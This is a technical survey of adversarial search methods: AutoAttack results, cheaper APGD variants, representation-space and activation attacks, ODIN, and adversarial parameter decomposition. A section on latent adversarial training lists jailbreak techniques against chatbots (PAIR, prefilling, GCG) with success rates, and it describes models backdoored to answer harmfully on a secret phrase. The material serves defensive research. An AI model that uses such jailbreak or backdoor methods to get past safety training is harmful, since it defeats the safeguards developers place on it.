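In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the L-infinity norm had 98 defended networks and one ordinary network for comparison. The network that Mądry and colleagues released ranked 79th. The best AutoAttack score for a conventional network rose from 59.53% among those from 2019 to 65.88% in October 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. The top five networks all get part of their robustness from synthetic training images, and the first-placed network used 300 million of them.

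No entry was dated later than 2024, which may mean progress has slowed or only that people have submitted fewer models. The best network on CIFAR-100 scored 42.67%.

### Cheaper and stronger searches

The targeted version of APGD takes the most computation because it runs once for each of nine wrong classes. Al-Najjar and Jelasity get almost the same result from a single untargeted run in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (ESANN, April 2026).

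APGD computes a gradient at its starting point before the main loop. The simpler hybrid uses cross-entropy for this first gradient and DLR for the later ones. On one CIFAR-10 network, that change alone lowered robust accuracy from 68.23% to 67.67%. Reversing the order of the losses left it at 69.55%. The first gradient may matter so much because APGD's first step can cross the whole box.

The stronger version adds a few steps that push each image away from the class ranked tenth, which is the least likely class on CIFAR-10. Once those classes become stable, the search continues with ordinary DLR. The table compares this version with the two standard forms of APGD. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

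| Dataset and network | Untargeted DLR | Hybrid | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 68.23% in 276 s | 67.44% in 275 s | 67.29% in 1,938 s |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.61% in 1,374 s | 70.74% in 1,372 s | 70.73% in 9,897 s |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 39.59% in 216 s | 38.94% in 215 s | 38.81% in 1,241 s |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 66.21% in 739 s | 64.72% in 742 s | 64.02% in 4,965 s |
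| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 32.52% in 647 s | 31.40% in 648 s | 31.28% in 3,294 s |

The hybrid was within 0.2 points of targeted APGD on 11 of the 12 networks tested and 0.7 points behind on the SVHN network. On the networks in the table, it took between a fifth and a seventh of the time. Adding it to targeted APGD makes little difference. On the first network, the two combined left 67.25%, 0.04 points below targeted APGD alone.

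Adding computation also helps less than adapting the attack. Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran APGD with five restarts on the CIFAR-100 network with MeanSparse. Their best combination left accuracy at 44.31%, about half a point below AutoAttack's score, while the adapted attack lowered that score by 2.5 points.

Hou and colleagues reduce the computation in each step instead. Consecutive PGD steps change the image only slightly, so many layers receive nearly the same input as in the previous step. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the input to a layer changed by up to 9.1% at the first step they measured, but by no more than 1% from the fourth step onwards. On an ordinary ResNet-18, the inputs to some layers still changed by almost 10% at the end. Their attack, Spiking-PGD, reuses a layer's previous output when the layer's input has changed by less than a set threshold.

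A reused output does not depend on the current input, so its gradient is zero, and the attack would mask its own gradients. Hou and colleagues avoid this by passing the gradient backwards as if the layer had computed a new output. The backward pass must therefore still go through every layer, so running time probably falls by a smaller proportion than the number of forward computations.

Spiking-PGD left models with lower accuracy than PGD did for the same amount of computation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and its advantage was largest when computation was most limited. The version that Hou and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 adds AutoAttack to the comparison. AutoAttack did worse than the other attacks given equal computation, which is unsurprising because it is an ensemble designed for a long search and the reference budget was only 20 PGD steps.

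They also claim that Spiking-PGD can reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by up to 70% without loss of performance, but their detailed CIFAR-10 results support a smaller reduction. Training with full PGD gave 48.75% robust accuracy. Spiking-PGD gave 48.88% with 56% of the computation, 47.45% with 44%, and 43.66% with 28%.

MALT, a 2024 attack by Melamed and colleagues, holds the record for the lowest robust accuracy on the best CIFAR-100 network. It reduced AutoAttack's 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in the 10,000-image test set. A new attack has little room to improve on AutoAttack's score on a conventional network like this one, so its main possible benefit is using less computation.

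### Running only part of AutoAttack

Leaving out some of the ensemble's attacks also saves computation. One of the 2026 papers discussed earlier omits FAB, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity combine only the two forms of APGD. Without FAB and Square Attack, a surviving image requires 2,000 predictions instead of at least 8,800.

On conventional networks, this makes almost no difference to the score. RobustBench gives full-ensemble scores for several of the networks that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked, including the three in this table.

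| Dataset and network | Both forms of APGD | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.31% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.73% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.67% |

Croce and colleagues ran only targeted APGD when they compared robustness across classes, with three target classes and 20 steps for each, which takes about 120 predictions per image. The results differed from those of the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average. That is accurate enough to study broad trends, but not to rank networks that are a few tenths of a point apart.

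Leaving out attacks to save compute is risky when testing a new kind of defence. Without Square Attack, the measured accuracy of the model by Xiao and colleagues would have been more than ten percentage points higher. RobustBench's warning also could not have appeared, because it depends on comparing Square Attack with the other three attacks in AutoAttack.

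## Replacing the label with a target in representation space

FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD (APGD) can also search for an input change that moves a representation, either away from its starting point or towards a chosen vector. The argument for using them this way has four premises:

1. The search needs only a differentiable number and a set that is easy to project onto.
2. Small changes to the input can move a representation a long way.
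3. The budget keeps the input's content fixed, so the movement is informative.
4. A stronger search gives a more trustworthy result.

If all four premises hold, anyone who studies a representation can use the same search and change only its goal. The first premise is nearly true by definition, while the third and fourth need the most qualification.

### A differentiable number and a box

FGSM and PGD use a class only if the objective does, so both work on an encoder, a network that turns an input into a representation and may have no classes. Both methods can also perturb activations or weights instead of the input.

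Take a linear encoder with two inputs and two outputs, whose weight matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, −1). A perturbation δ = (a, b) moves the representation by (a + 2b, 3a − b). Suppose the goal is to move it by (1, 0) with ε = 0.2. The objective is minus the squared distance that remains:

J = −[ (a + 2b − 1)² + (3a − b)² ].

The distance to the target starts at 1. The gradient of J at δ = 0 is (2, 4), so FGSM raises both inputs by 0.2. This moves the representation by (0.6, 0.4) and reduces the distance to 0.566. The best perturbation within the budget is (0.12, 0.2), which moves the representation by (0.52, 0.16) and leaves a distance of 0.506. An exact match would need a perturbation of about (0.14, 0.43), which exceeds the budget.

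FGSM misses the best point here even though the encoder is linear. A linear score is highest at a corner of the box, but the distance to a target may be smallest on an edge or inside the box. Sign steps of a fixed size have trouble stopping at such a point. PGD from δ = 0 with a step of 0.05 reaches (0.1, 0.2) after four steps and then alternates between that point and (0.15, 0.2), with distances of 0.510 and 0.515. Shorter steps, like those APGD takes when progress stalls, would come closer to the minimum of 0.506.

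A general optimiser such as Adam would work largely as well. Like AdaGrad, Adam scales each coordinate's step using that coordinate's past gradients, and its first step is the sign step. Adam with clipping after every update is therefore PGD with a different step rule.

Sign steps are convenient here because the scale of activations is arbitrary. If the encoder's outputs and the desired shift were both 1,000 times larger, FGSM and PGD would take the same steps, while plain gradient ascent would need a new step size.

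Bouchet and Vidal (2025), in *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, compared several rules for finding inputs that make a trained network's output score highly on another function, rather than inputs that cause errors. The network might, for instance, stand in for a slow engineering simulation. At each step, they worked out which way the output should move and used an attack to find an input change that moved it that way.

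In one test, the goal was to blend 100 images so that ResNet18, an image classifier, gave the blend the same class probabilities as one particular image. One-step and multi-step attacks found directions that improved the match more often than the plain gradient did, mainly when the search could move further from the current point. Repeated attacks still got stuck near the starting point, as did plain gradient ascent and BFGS, a general optimiser that estimates curvature. Only methods that included a gradient-free search came close to the best blend. Sign steps can therefore work better than the raw gradient for local improvements, but attacks don't replace a global search.

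The first premise also has a practical problem, because attack software often does not let the user change the objective. Of the six packages Bouchet and Vidal list, five use the cross-entropy loss, which is unsuitable for moving a vector in a chosen direction. Suppose the output should move towards (1, 0) but actually moves by (−0.1, −1). Cross-entropy turns the target and the output into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between coordinates, and the output's first coordinate is now 0.9 above its second. The loss therefore falls from 0.69 to 0.58, even though the first coordinate has moved the wrong way. With squared distance, a lower loss always means some movement in the desired direction. Bouchet and Vidal kept the existing software but gave it only the part of the movement that lies along the desired direction, which removes the false sign of progress.

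### When the gradient at the start is zero

The goal of the search may be to move the representation as far as possible from where it began, with no particular destination. For the same encoder, the objective is then

J = (a + 2b)² + (3a − b)² = 10a² − 2ab + 5b².

At δ = 0 the representation has not moved, so J is at its minimum. Since J is differentiable, its gradient there is zero, and the sign of zero is zero. Plain FGSM therefore returns the original input, and PGD started at x stays there. Taking the square root of J does not help, because the gradient formula for the distance divides zero by zero at δ = 0.

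An evaluator who ran FGSM from x would measure a movement of exactly zero, but not because the representation is robust. The corner (0.2, −0.2) and its opposite both move the representation by 0.825, and the other two corners move it by 0.721.

One remedy is a random start, which PGD normally includes. Any start other than δ = 0 gives this encoder a non-zero gradient. The start also determines where the search ends. From (0.01, −0.02), the signs of the gradient are plus and minus, and the search ends at one of the better corners. From (0.01, 0.01), both signs are plus, and the search ends at (0.2, 0.2). With very small steps, 42.5% of starts in the box lead to one of the two weaker corners, so restarts are still useful.

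*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) trains a classifier to give nearly the same class probabilities throughout a small region around each input. It compares the model's output at x + δ with its own output at x, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they agree. This comparison needs no correct label, so the method can learn from unlabelled images. The gradient is again zero at δ = 0, where the two outputs are identical, but the paper uses a different remedy, called power iteration.

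The search for δ, which in this method has a limited straight-line length, runs as follows:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at x + ξd, where ξ is tiny (10⁻⁶ in the experiments).
3. Divide the gradient by its length and use the result as the new d.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 as often as desired, then set δ = ε × d.

Close to x, the divergence is about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The gradient at x + ξd is about ξHd, so each round multiplies d by H without computing H. Repeating this turns d towards the direction in which the divergence curves most strongly.

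For the encoder, the matrix is proportional to one with rows (10, −1) and (−1, 5). Starting from equal parts of a and b, the direction becomes (0.914, 0.406), then (0.992, 0.127), then (0.999, −0.036), and converges to (0.982, −0.189). The second coordinate changes sign at the third round, and the signs then give a better corner of the box. Sign steps from (0.01, 0.01) never produce this change because they discard the sizes of the coordinates, which cause it. In more dimensions, the signs of the final direction do not always give the best corner.

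Miyato and colleagues found that using more than one round brought no substantial improvement. One round is close to FGSM with a random start, since both compute one gradient at a random point near x. Training with that one gradient still gave much lower error rates than training with random noise. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, a small convolutional network had an error rate of 18.56% when trained on random perturbations and 14.87% with virtual adversarial training. On MNIST with 100 labels, the rates were 6.81% and 1.36%.

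### How far a representation can move

The main evidence for the second premise comes from Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They chose a source image and a guide image from different classes and looked for a small change to the source that would give it nearly the same representation as the guide. In symbols, with φ for the representation at a chosen layer, they solved

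minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(guide)‖², subject to |δᵢ| < ε for every coordinate i.

"Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations" usually limited the change to each pixel to 10/255, slightly more than the customary 8/255. It used the optimiser L-BFGS-B, which estimates curvature from past gradients and accepts a limit on each variable. The allowed changes therefore formed the same box that PGD uses, but L-BFGS-B searches it differently.

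Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier with 154,587 input values. Its FC7 layer, close to the output, has 4,096 activations. Sabour and colleagues divided the distance between the altered image and the guide by the original distance between the source and the guide. A ratio of 1 means no progress, and 0 means an exact match. The table gives average ratios for the trained network and for two untrained ones.

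| Layer and weights | ε = 5/255 | ε = 10/255 | ε = 15/255 | ε = 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 (early layer), trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Conv2, random orthonormal | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| FC7 (late layer), trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| FC7, random orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| FC7, ordinary random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

At the usual budget, the search closed 88% of the distance to the target at FC7 in the trained network but only about a third at Conv2, so a small input change affects the late layer much more.

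The predicted class usually changed to the guide's, although the objective did not include the class. In 100 random pairs, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's class in 95 cases and never gave it the source's class. Other networks gave it the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

A small ratio could still be misleading, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a point can be fairly close to the guide and yet lie in a region that no real photograph reaches. Sabour and colleagues tested this by finding each altered image's nearest neighbours among training images of the predicted class. At FC7 in CaffeNet, the altered image and the guide shared all three nearest neighbours in 71% of pairs and at least two in 95%. A statistical model of the guide's surroundings also fitted the altered images well, whereas such a model fitted poorly when images had been altered in the usual way,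 to change the label. So the search had produced something close to an ordinary representation of the guide image.

The premise doesn't hold for every network. On handwritten digits and other low-resolution images, the researchers sometimes had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. On a version of CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the search often failed at FC7 but still worked on the raw class scores. They suspect that fine-tuning had distorted FC7 so much that straight-line distance there was no longer very meaningful. A failed search may therefore reflect a poor choice of layer or distance measure.

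### What the movement says about the representation

The third premise is the most interesting part of the argument. If a picture looks the same to a person before and after the perturbation, but its representation has moved to that of a different picture, then the representation depends on something other than what the person sees.

Some attacks change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of attacked images no longer match their label at 8/255, but their estimate came from attacks on a very robust classifier, where an attack may have to alter the picture's real content to succeed. Sabour and colleagues inspected their altered photographs and judged that the guide was never perceptible at the usual budget. They also raised the budget for layers near the input, which makes the noise easier to see. An evaluator can show the images to people and leave out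 those whose content has changed.

In the table, the ratios at FC7 for an untrained network with random orthonormal weights are almost the same as for the trained network. The untrained network has learned nothing about dogs or cars, but a small perturbation can still make its representation of a dog resemble its representation of a car. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the effect may come from the architecture.

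Moving a representation with an invisible perturbation shows that the representation does not reliably summarise visible content, whether the network is random or trained. It does not by itself show that training taught the network to rely on invisible details. That claim requires evidence that the trained network's representations move further than an untrained network's under the same budget, or move differently. Other experiments are needed to test whether perturbations exploit patterns that really do predict the class.

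Some uses of the search don't depend on this premise. In Bouchet and Vidal's work, the box limits only the length of each step, so the input may end up far from where it started.

### When a stronger search helps

If a search finds a perturbation that brings a representation close to its target, that perturbation proves it can be done, however weak the search. The strength of the search matters when an evaluator claims that no small change to the input can move the representation far, because a weak search could miss such a change.

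To test the idea that networks are too linear, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and searched the box for the best perturbation under this approximation. On the real network, these perturbations never brought the FC7 ratio below about 0.8, while the full search reached 0.12 at 10/255. A researcher who ran only the linear version would have concluded that the representation was fairly stable. FGSM also relies on a linear approximation at the source image, so its failure to move a representation is poor evidence that the representation is stable.

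A stronger search may not help when the perturbation is only one part of another task. Virtual adversarial training did not benefit much from more rounds of search. In preliminary tests, Bouchet and Vidal found that PGD and a one-step attack with a random start gave similar results, so they chose the one-step attack because it was faster.

A stronger search can also exploit an objective that measures the wrong thing. APGD keeps the point with the highest value of J, which only makes sense if J is the same function at every step. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, used APGD on an objective computed from a model's internal activity. They filled the part of the input they couldn't control with random samples and replaced one every 50 steps. Each replacement changed the value of J for the same perturbation.

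Suppose one perturbation averages 0.5 over all samples but scores 0.9 on an easy one, while a better perturbation averages 0.6 but scores 0.7 on the sample in use when the search finds it. The standard rule returns the worse perturbation. It can also disrupt the search, because APGD goes back to the point it has recorded as best whenever it halves the step size.

Seip and Hein instead kept the best point from each 50-step period in the last 40% of the search, then chose among these points by testing them on samples the search had not used. This helped slightly in two of the three settings they tested and did slight harm in the third. More generally, it is better to judge the final perturbation by the outcome that matters, on fresh samples, and to use J only to guide the search.

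### What carries over from AutoAttack

Much of AutoAttack depends on class labels, so it cannot simply be pointed at a representation.

| Part | What it needs | With a representation objective |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | A non-zero gradient at the start | Works unchanged |
| PGD | A gradient and a projection | Works unchanged |
| APGD's step rule | Values of J that are comparable between steps | Works if J stays fixed |
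| DLR loss | Logits and a correct class | Has no meaning |
| FAB | A boundary between two classes | Has no boundary to look for |
| Square Attack | A score to compare before and after a change | The random search works with a new score |
| Success test | A predicted label | Needs a replacement |

Croce and Hein define APGD for any function J and any set with a projection, and only later choose a classification loss for J. The checkpoints only compare values of J with each other, so the size of the values does not matter. With sign steps, minimising a distance therefore gives the same search as minimising its square, except for rounding and when the distance is zero.

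The DLR loss can't be computed for an encoder without classes, because it has no logits. Dividing the remaining distance by the original distance makes results comparable between layers, as in the table of ratios, but does not change the direction of any sign step.

To use FAB, a researcher could define a boundary, such as the point where the representation has covered half the distance to the target, and search for the smallest perturbation that crosses it. The result would depend on an arbitrary threshold, and the search would need new code and tests.

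Replacing the label with a distance removes the success test, and this change matters most in practice. AutoAttack can stop at the classifier's first wrong answer, but a distance has no equivalent stopping point, so the search has to run for its full length. The result is a range of distances across images, which means little without a comparison such as random noise of the same size. An evaluation that runs APGD on a distance has therefore not run AutoAttack, and AutoAttack's record on classifiers is not evidence that the evaluation is reliable.

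### ODIN: a step that raises confidence

A classifier gives an answer even for an image unlike anything in its training data, often with high confidence. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN to detect such images without retraining the network. ODIN is a well-known reuse of FGSM that reverses the direction of FGSM's step.

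ODIN first divides the logits by a large temperature, often 1,000, before computing the probabilities. Let S be the highest of these probabilities. The method then changes the image by

δ = ε × sign(∇ log S),

which makes the classifier more confident in the class it already prefers. It computes S again for the altered image and treats the image as unfamiliar if S is below a threshold. Because ODIN raises the probability of the predicted class, it needs no label.

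The step helps because S tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. By the approximation behind FGSM, log S rises by about ε × ‖∇ log S‖₁, so the step adds information about how steeply the confidence changes around the image, which the confidence alone does not contain. Very small steps are enough. Liang and colleagues tried ε from 0 to 0.004 and used 0.0012 in one of their main examples, about 1/26 of the usual attack budget.

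In that example, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 had to tell CIFAR-10 images from crops of Tiny-ImageNet images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the detector also accepted 34.7% of the Tiny-ImageNet crops with plain confidence and 4.3% with ODIN. The task is harder for a network trained on CIFAR-100. When the Tiny-ImageNet images were shrunk to fit instead of cropped, ODIN reduced the share accepted from 82.2% to 44.3%.

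According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the temperature generally separates the two groups more than the FGSM perturbation does. The researchers chose ε separately for each unfamiliar dataset using images from it, which a real detector may not have. They report that the choice of dataset for tuning seems unimportant, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) treats the reliance on unfamiliar images as a weakness and changes the procedure so that ε can be chosen without them.

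### Feature-space attacks that still aim at errors

An attack can have a representation in its objective and still be meant to make the classifier give a wrong answer. In that case, the researchers would call a run a failure if the representation moved as intended but the classifier still gave the right answer. Sabour and colleagues would not, since they were studying the representation itself.

In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues also move an image's activations towards those of an image from another class. They say the L-BFGS search used by Sabour's group takes a lot of computation. Their attack starts at x and takes ten sign steps of ε/10 with momentum. The steps add up to at most ε per pixel, so the image stays inside the box and needs clipping only to keep the colours valid. They aimed to fool a second network without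 using its weights, on the theory that different networks learn similar intermediate features.

Their attack targets the representation in order to change predictions, and all four of their measures of success count predictions. They computed perturbations on a DenseNet-121 at ε = 0.07 and applied them to a ResNet-50, which misclassified 91.42% of CIFAR-10 images, 7.4 percentage points more than under the best competing attack. The ResNet-50 also put over 30 percentage points more of the images in the attacker's chosen class than it did under a leading attack on the class scores.

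*FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) attacks networks that assign a class to every pixel. One part of its objective increases the angle between the features at each location and their original values. The other makes the features of similar-looking objects, such as two cars in the same street, less alike. The first part has a zero gradient at the original image, but PGD's random start avoids that point, and the first step uses only the second part. Park, Park and Shin judge the attack by how well it misleads networks other than the one used to create it.

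*Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (2020) keeps a class label as the target but uses the attack to explain what a network has learned. It adds up perturbations over many steps until visible features of the target class appear in them. With classifiers trained to resist attacks, the same procedure can generate images and fill in missing parts of photographs.

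## Perturbing activations and weights instead of inputs

A search can also keep the input fixed and add δ to a hidden layer's activations, or change the weights. The algorithm stays almost the same, but it is harder to choose which perturbations to allow and to interpret a successful one.

### The ball around a hidden state

Let a be the activations at layer l, and let h be the rest of the network, from layer l + 1 to the output. The problem becomes

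maximise J( h(a + δ) ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Each step needs to run only the layers after l, so it takes less computation than a step on the input. Most work of this kind limits the L2 norm of δ, so projection scales δ down to length ε whenever it is longer.

People can check that an altered image still shows the same thing, but they cannot do this with a vector of activations.

The size of ε also means little on its own, because the scale of a layer's activations is arbitrary. Suppose a ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, has an activation of 2, and the next layer multiplies it by 3, so it contributes 6. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the activation becomes 20, but the contribution is still 6 and the network's output is the same. Adding a δ of 0.5 to the activation, however, now changes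 the contribution by 0.15 instead of 1.5.

In *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by giving each model its own unit of length. For each data point, they find the closest misclassified point in the representation space, then define the overall distance from the data to these points as 1. Rescaling the activations rescales the unit too. This only works for a model with a decision boundary, so other models need a different reference distance.

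The perturbed state may also be one that no input produces. A ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, but adding δ can create one. This problem is greater in language models because they read discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). There are finitely many prompts of a given length, so they can produce only finitely many hidden states, while the ball contains infinitely many. An error at a + δ therefore proves that the later layers can go wrong, but not that any prompt will make them do so.

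### Training for better generalisation

Unreachable states matter less when the perturbation is used only in training. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) uses PGD on a hidden layer to make image classifiers more accurate on ordinary test images. The method, Learning to Perturb Activations (LPA), finds one δ for each class instead of one for each image. The search raises the loss for classes on which the classifier's accuracy is below average, which makes them harder during training, and lowers it for the other classes. It takes three steps, each using the average gradient over the class, and projects δ onto an L2 ball after every step.

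The radius of the ball depends on the class and on the layer:

ε for class c at layer l = β^(L − l) × ( ε₀ + Δε × |τ − s| ).

Here s is the statistic used to decide how to treat the class, such as its accuracy, τ is a reference value, and L is the number of layers. With the default β of 0.7, the radius three layers before the logits is about a third of the radius at the logits. Li uses a smaller radius in earlier layers because later layers can amplify an early perturbation. However, the factor depends only on depth, not on the size of the activations, so it doesn't solve the scaling problem. Li chooses the constants by validation. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, results were stable for a base ε between 0.05 and 0.3 and got worse above 0.5.

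These are the error rates on the standard CIFAR-100.

| Training method | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.56% | 18.85% |
| Dropout (random activations set to zero) | 23.85% | 18.12% |
| Manifold Mixup (activations of two images blended) | 23.28% | 17.65% |
| Learned perturbation of the logits | 22.65% | 17.08% |
| LPA | 21.92% | 16.48% |

LPA also did best on four benchmarks that test a classifier on a style of image left out of training, beating the strongest competitor, SWAD, by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. It increased training time on ResNet-110 by about 18%.

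The gain over random perturbations is clear, but it could come from the worst-case search itself or from treating strong and weak classes differently. Telling these apart would require a result for a worst-case search on each image at the same layer, which the table doesn't include.

Perturbing the logits directly can already move them in every direction. Perturbing the layer before them therefore cannot produce more changes to the logits, though Li also argues that it can. If an earlier layer is perturbed instead, the same δ can change the logits differently for each image, because the layers after it are nonlinear.

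### Latent adversarial training of language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. Adversarial training on these prompts requires a slow search over discrete tokens. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead searches the continuous hidden states, so developers also do not need a working jailbreak. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used an untargeted form, in which the search only pushes the model away from the desired answer.

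Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the search targeted. For each harmful request, they have a refusal and a harmful answer. The attack and the training pull in opposite directions:

- **Attack:** minimise over δ the sum −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal)), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.
- **Training:** minimise over the weights the sum −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer)), plus a term for ordinary requests.

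The model computes both probabilities with δ added to its hidden states, but processes ordinary requests without δ. The last term keeps the model useful, for example by penalising changes from the original model's predictions. PGD perturbs only the prompt's positions, since the two answers differ, and does so at four evenly spaced layers. Each layer has its own ε, which the researchers chose by trying several values.

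The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B. The last column shows the results with adversarial training added on both the token embeddings (the model's first vectors) and the hidden layers.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
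| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG (gradient-guided search over tokens) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), higher is better | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The general knowledge score therefore fell by about 2.6 points. Part of the gain came from perturbing the embeddings. When Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the embeddings in training Llama-2-7B, the success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 27.7% to 4.3%. Perturbing the hidden layers as well gave the best robustness on average. The full procedure took about nine times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, while R2D2, which trains against GCG attacks, took more than 6,000 times as many.

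The second test used five models with backdoors, which made them answer harmfully when given a secret phrase. The researchers fine-tuned the models to prefer harmless answers, without using the phrase, and scored the answers with a separate model. For one backdoor, the score with the phrase rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 2.7 after fine-tuning with LAT. For another, LAT raised it only to 0.0, compared with 3.9 without the phrase, so the phrase still had a considerable effect. MMLU scores usually fell by less than one point, but fell by 2.3 for one model trained with guesses at the phrase.

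The unlearning tests show most clearly that LAT makes knowledge harder to recover but evidently leaves most of it in the model. The original model correctly answered 62.5% of a set of questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. One unlearning method reduced this to 37.4% without LAT and 26.9% with it. The researchers then retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples from the texts it was supposed to forget, and accuracy rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it.

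Sheshadri and colleagues also tried fitting the ball to the shape of the activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. They rescaled the space so that the variation was equal in all directions, limited δ there, and converted it back. In an experiment on forgetting the Harry Potter books, they report weaker forgetting but a better trade-off with general ability. However, MMLU scores with LAT were almost the same for the rescaled ball (44.0%) and the ordinary one (43.9%). The trade-off looks better mainly because the baseline without LAT scored lower in the rescaled experiment, which also trained a smaller set of weights.

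Researchers were still using LAT in 2026, but had no common standard for ε. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps with an ε of 6.0 at the embedding and three later layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses eight steps with an ε of 2.0 at four layers, and keeps the same ε for three models from different developers. We cannot say which setting allows the stronger attack without knowing the norms of each model's activation vectors.

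### Splitting weights into removable parts

For a single input, perturbing the output of a weight matrix W has the same effect as perturbing the matrix itself:

( W + δaᵀ / ‖a‖² ) a = Wa + δ.

The added matrix has rank one, so it responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split all the weight matrices in a small language model into rank-one matrices to explain how the model computes its answers. They use PGD to check that the explanation is not spurious. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

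VPD writes each matrix as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where each UVᵀ is a rank-one part and Δ is whatever the parts leave out. A second network reads the model's activations and gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. A part with g = 1 has to stay. A part with g = 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. Training also penalises high importances, so that only a few parts count as important at any one position.

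Removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once can leave the output unchanged even if some of them matter. For example, if one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 3.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example. For every training text, someone could invent a part that reproduces the model's output on that text and call it unimportant on every other text. Removing the unimportant parts would leave a perfect reproduction on every text, but the parts would only be a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the model works. VPD therefore requires that the output stay the same for every combination of full and partial removals of the unimportant parts. A lookup table fails this test because parts invented for other texts interfere when they are left in.

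### The search for the worst combination

Each part gets a mask m, by which the method multiplies it:

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with 0 ≤ r ≤ 1.

An important part with g = 1 always has a mask of 1. For a part with g = 0, the mask equals r and can take any value from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept). The remainder Δ always counts as unimportant. The search then solves

maximise the divergence between the original output and the masked output over r.

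The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. Each r must lie between 0 and 1, so the allowed values form a box, the L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every r is 0.5. Projection again means clipping each value to its allowed range.

This box avoids the scaling problem of activation space, since its edges have a fixed meaning and there is no ε to tune. But the decomposition itself controls the range of the masks. If every importance were 1, the search could change only Δ. The penalty on high importances prevents training from setting them all to 1.

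Random masks are a much weaker test. In the example with the two cancelling parts, independent random values of r change the output by 1 on average, while the worst choice changes it by 3. With thousands of parts, the gap can be far larger. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained with random masks alone, a search could later find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. They now train with both random masks and masks found by search.

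Running a full search at every training step would take too much computation, so training uses a persistent adversary. It keeps its values of r from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per batch with the Adam optimiser, clipping them after each update. The adversary might get stuck in a poor local maximum during training, which would make the decomposition look better than it is. For evaluation, the researchers therefore start a new PGD search on every batch.

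In this evaluation, the search must also use the same r for a given part on every text in the batch, so it cannot choose a separate mask for each text.

### What the search found

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers. VPD decomposed its 24 weight matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the embeddings. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts ended up in use, and on average 205 of them had an importance above zero at any one position.

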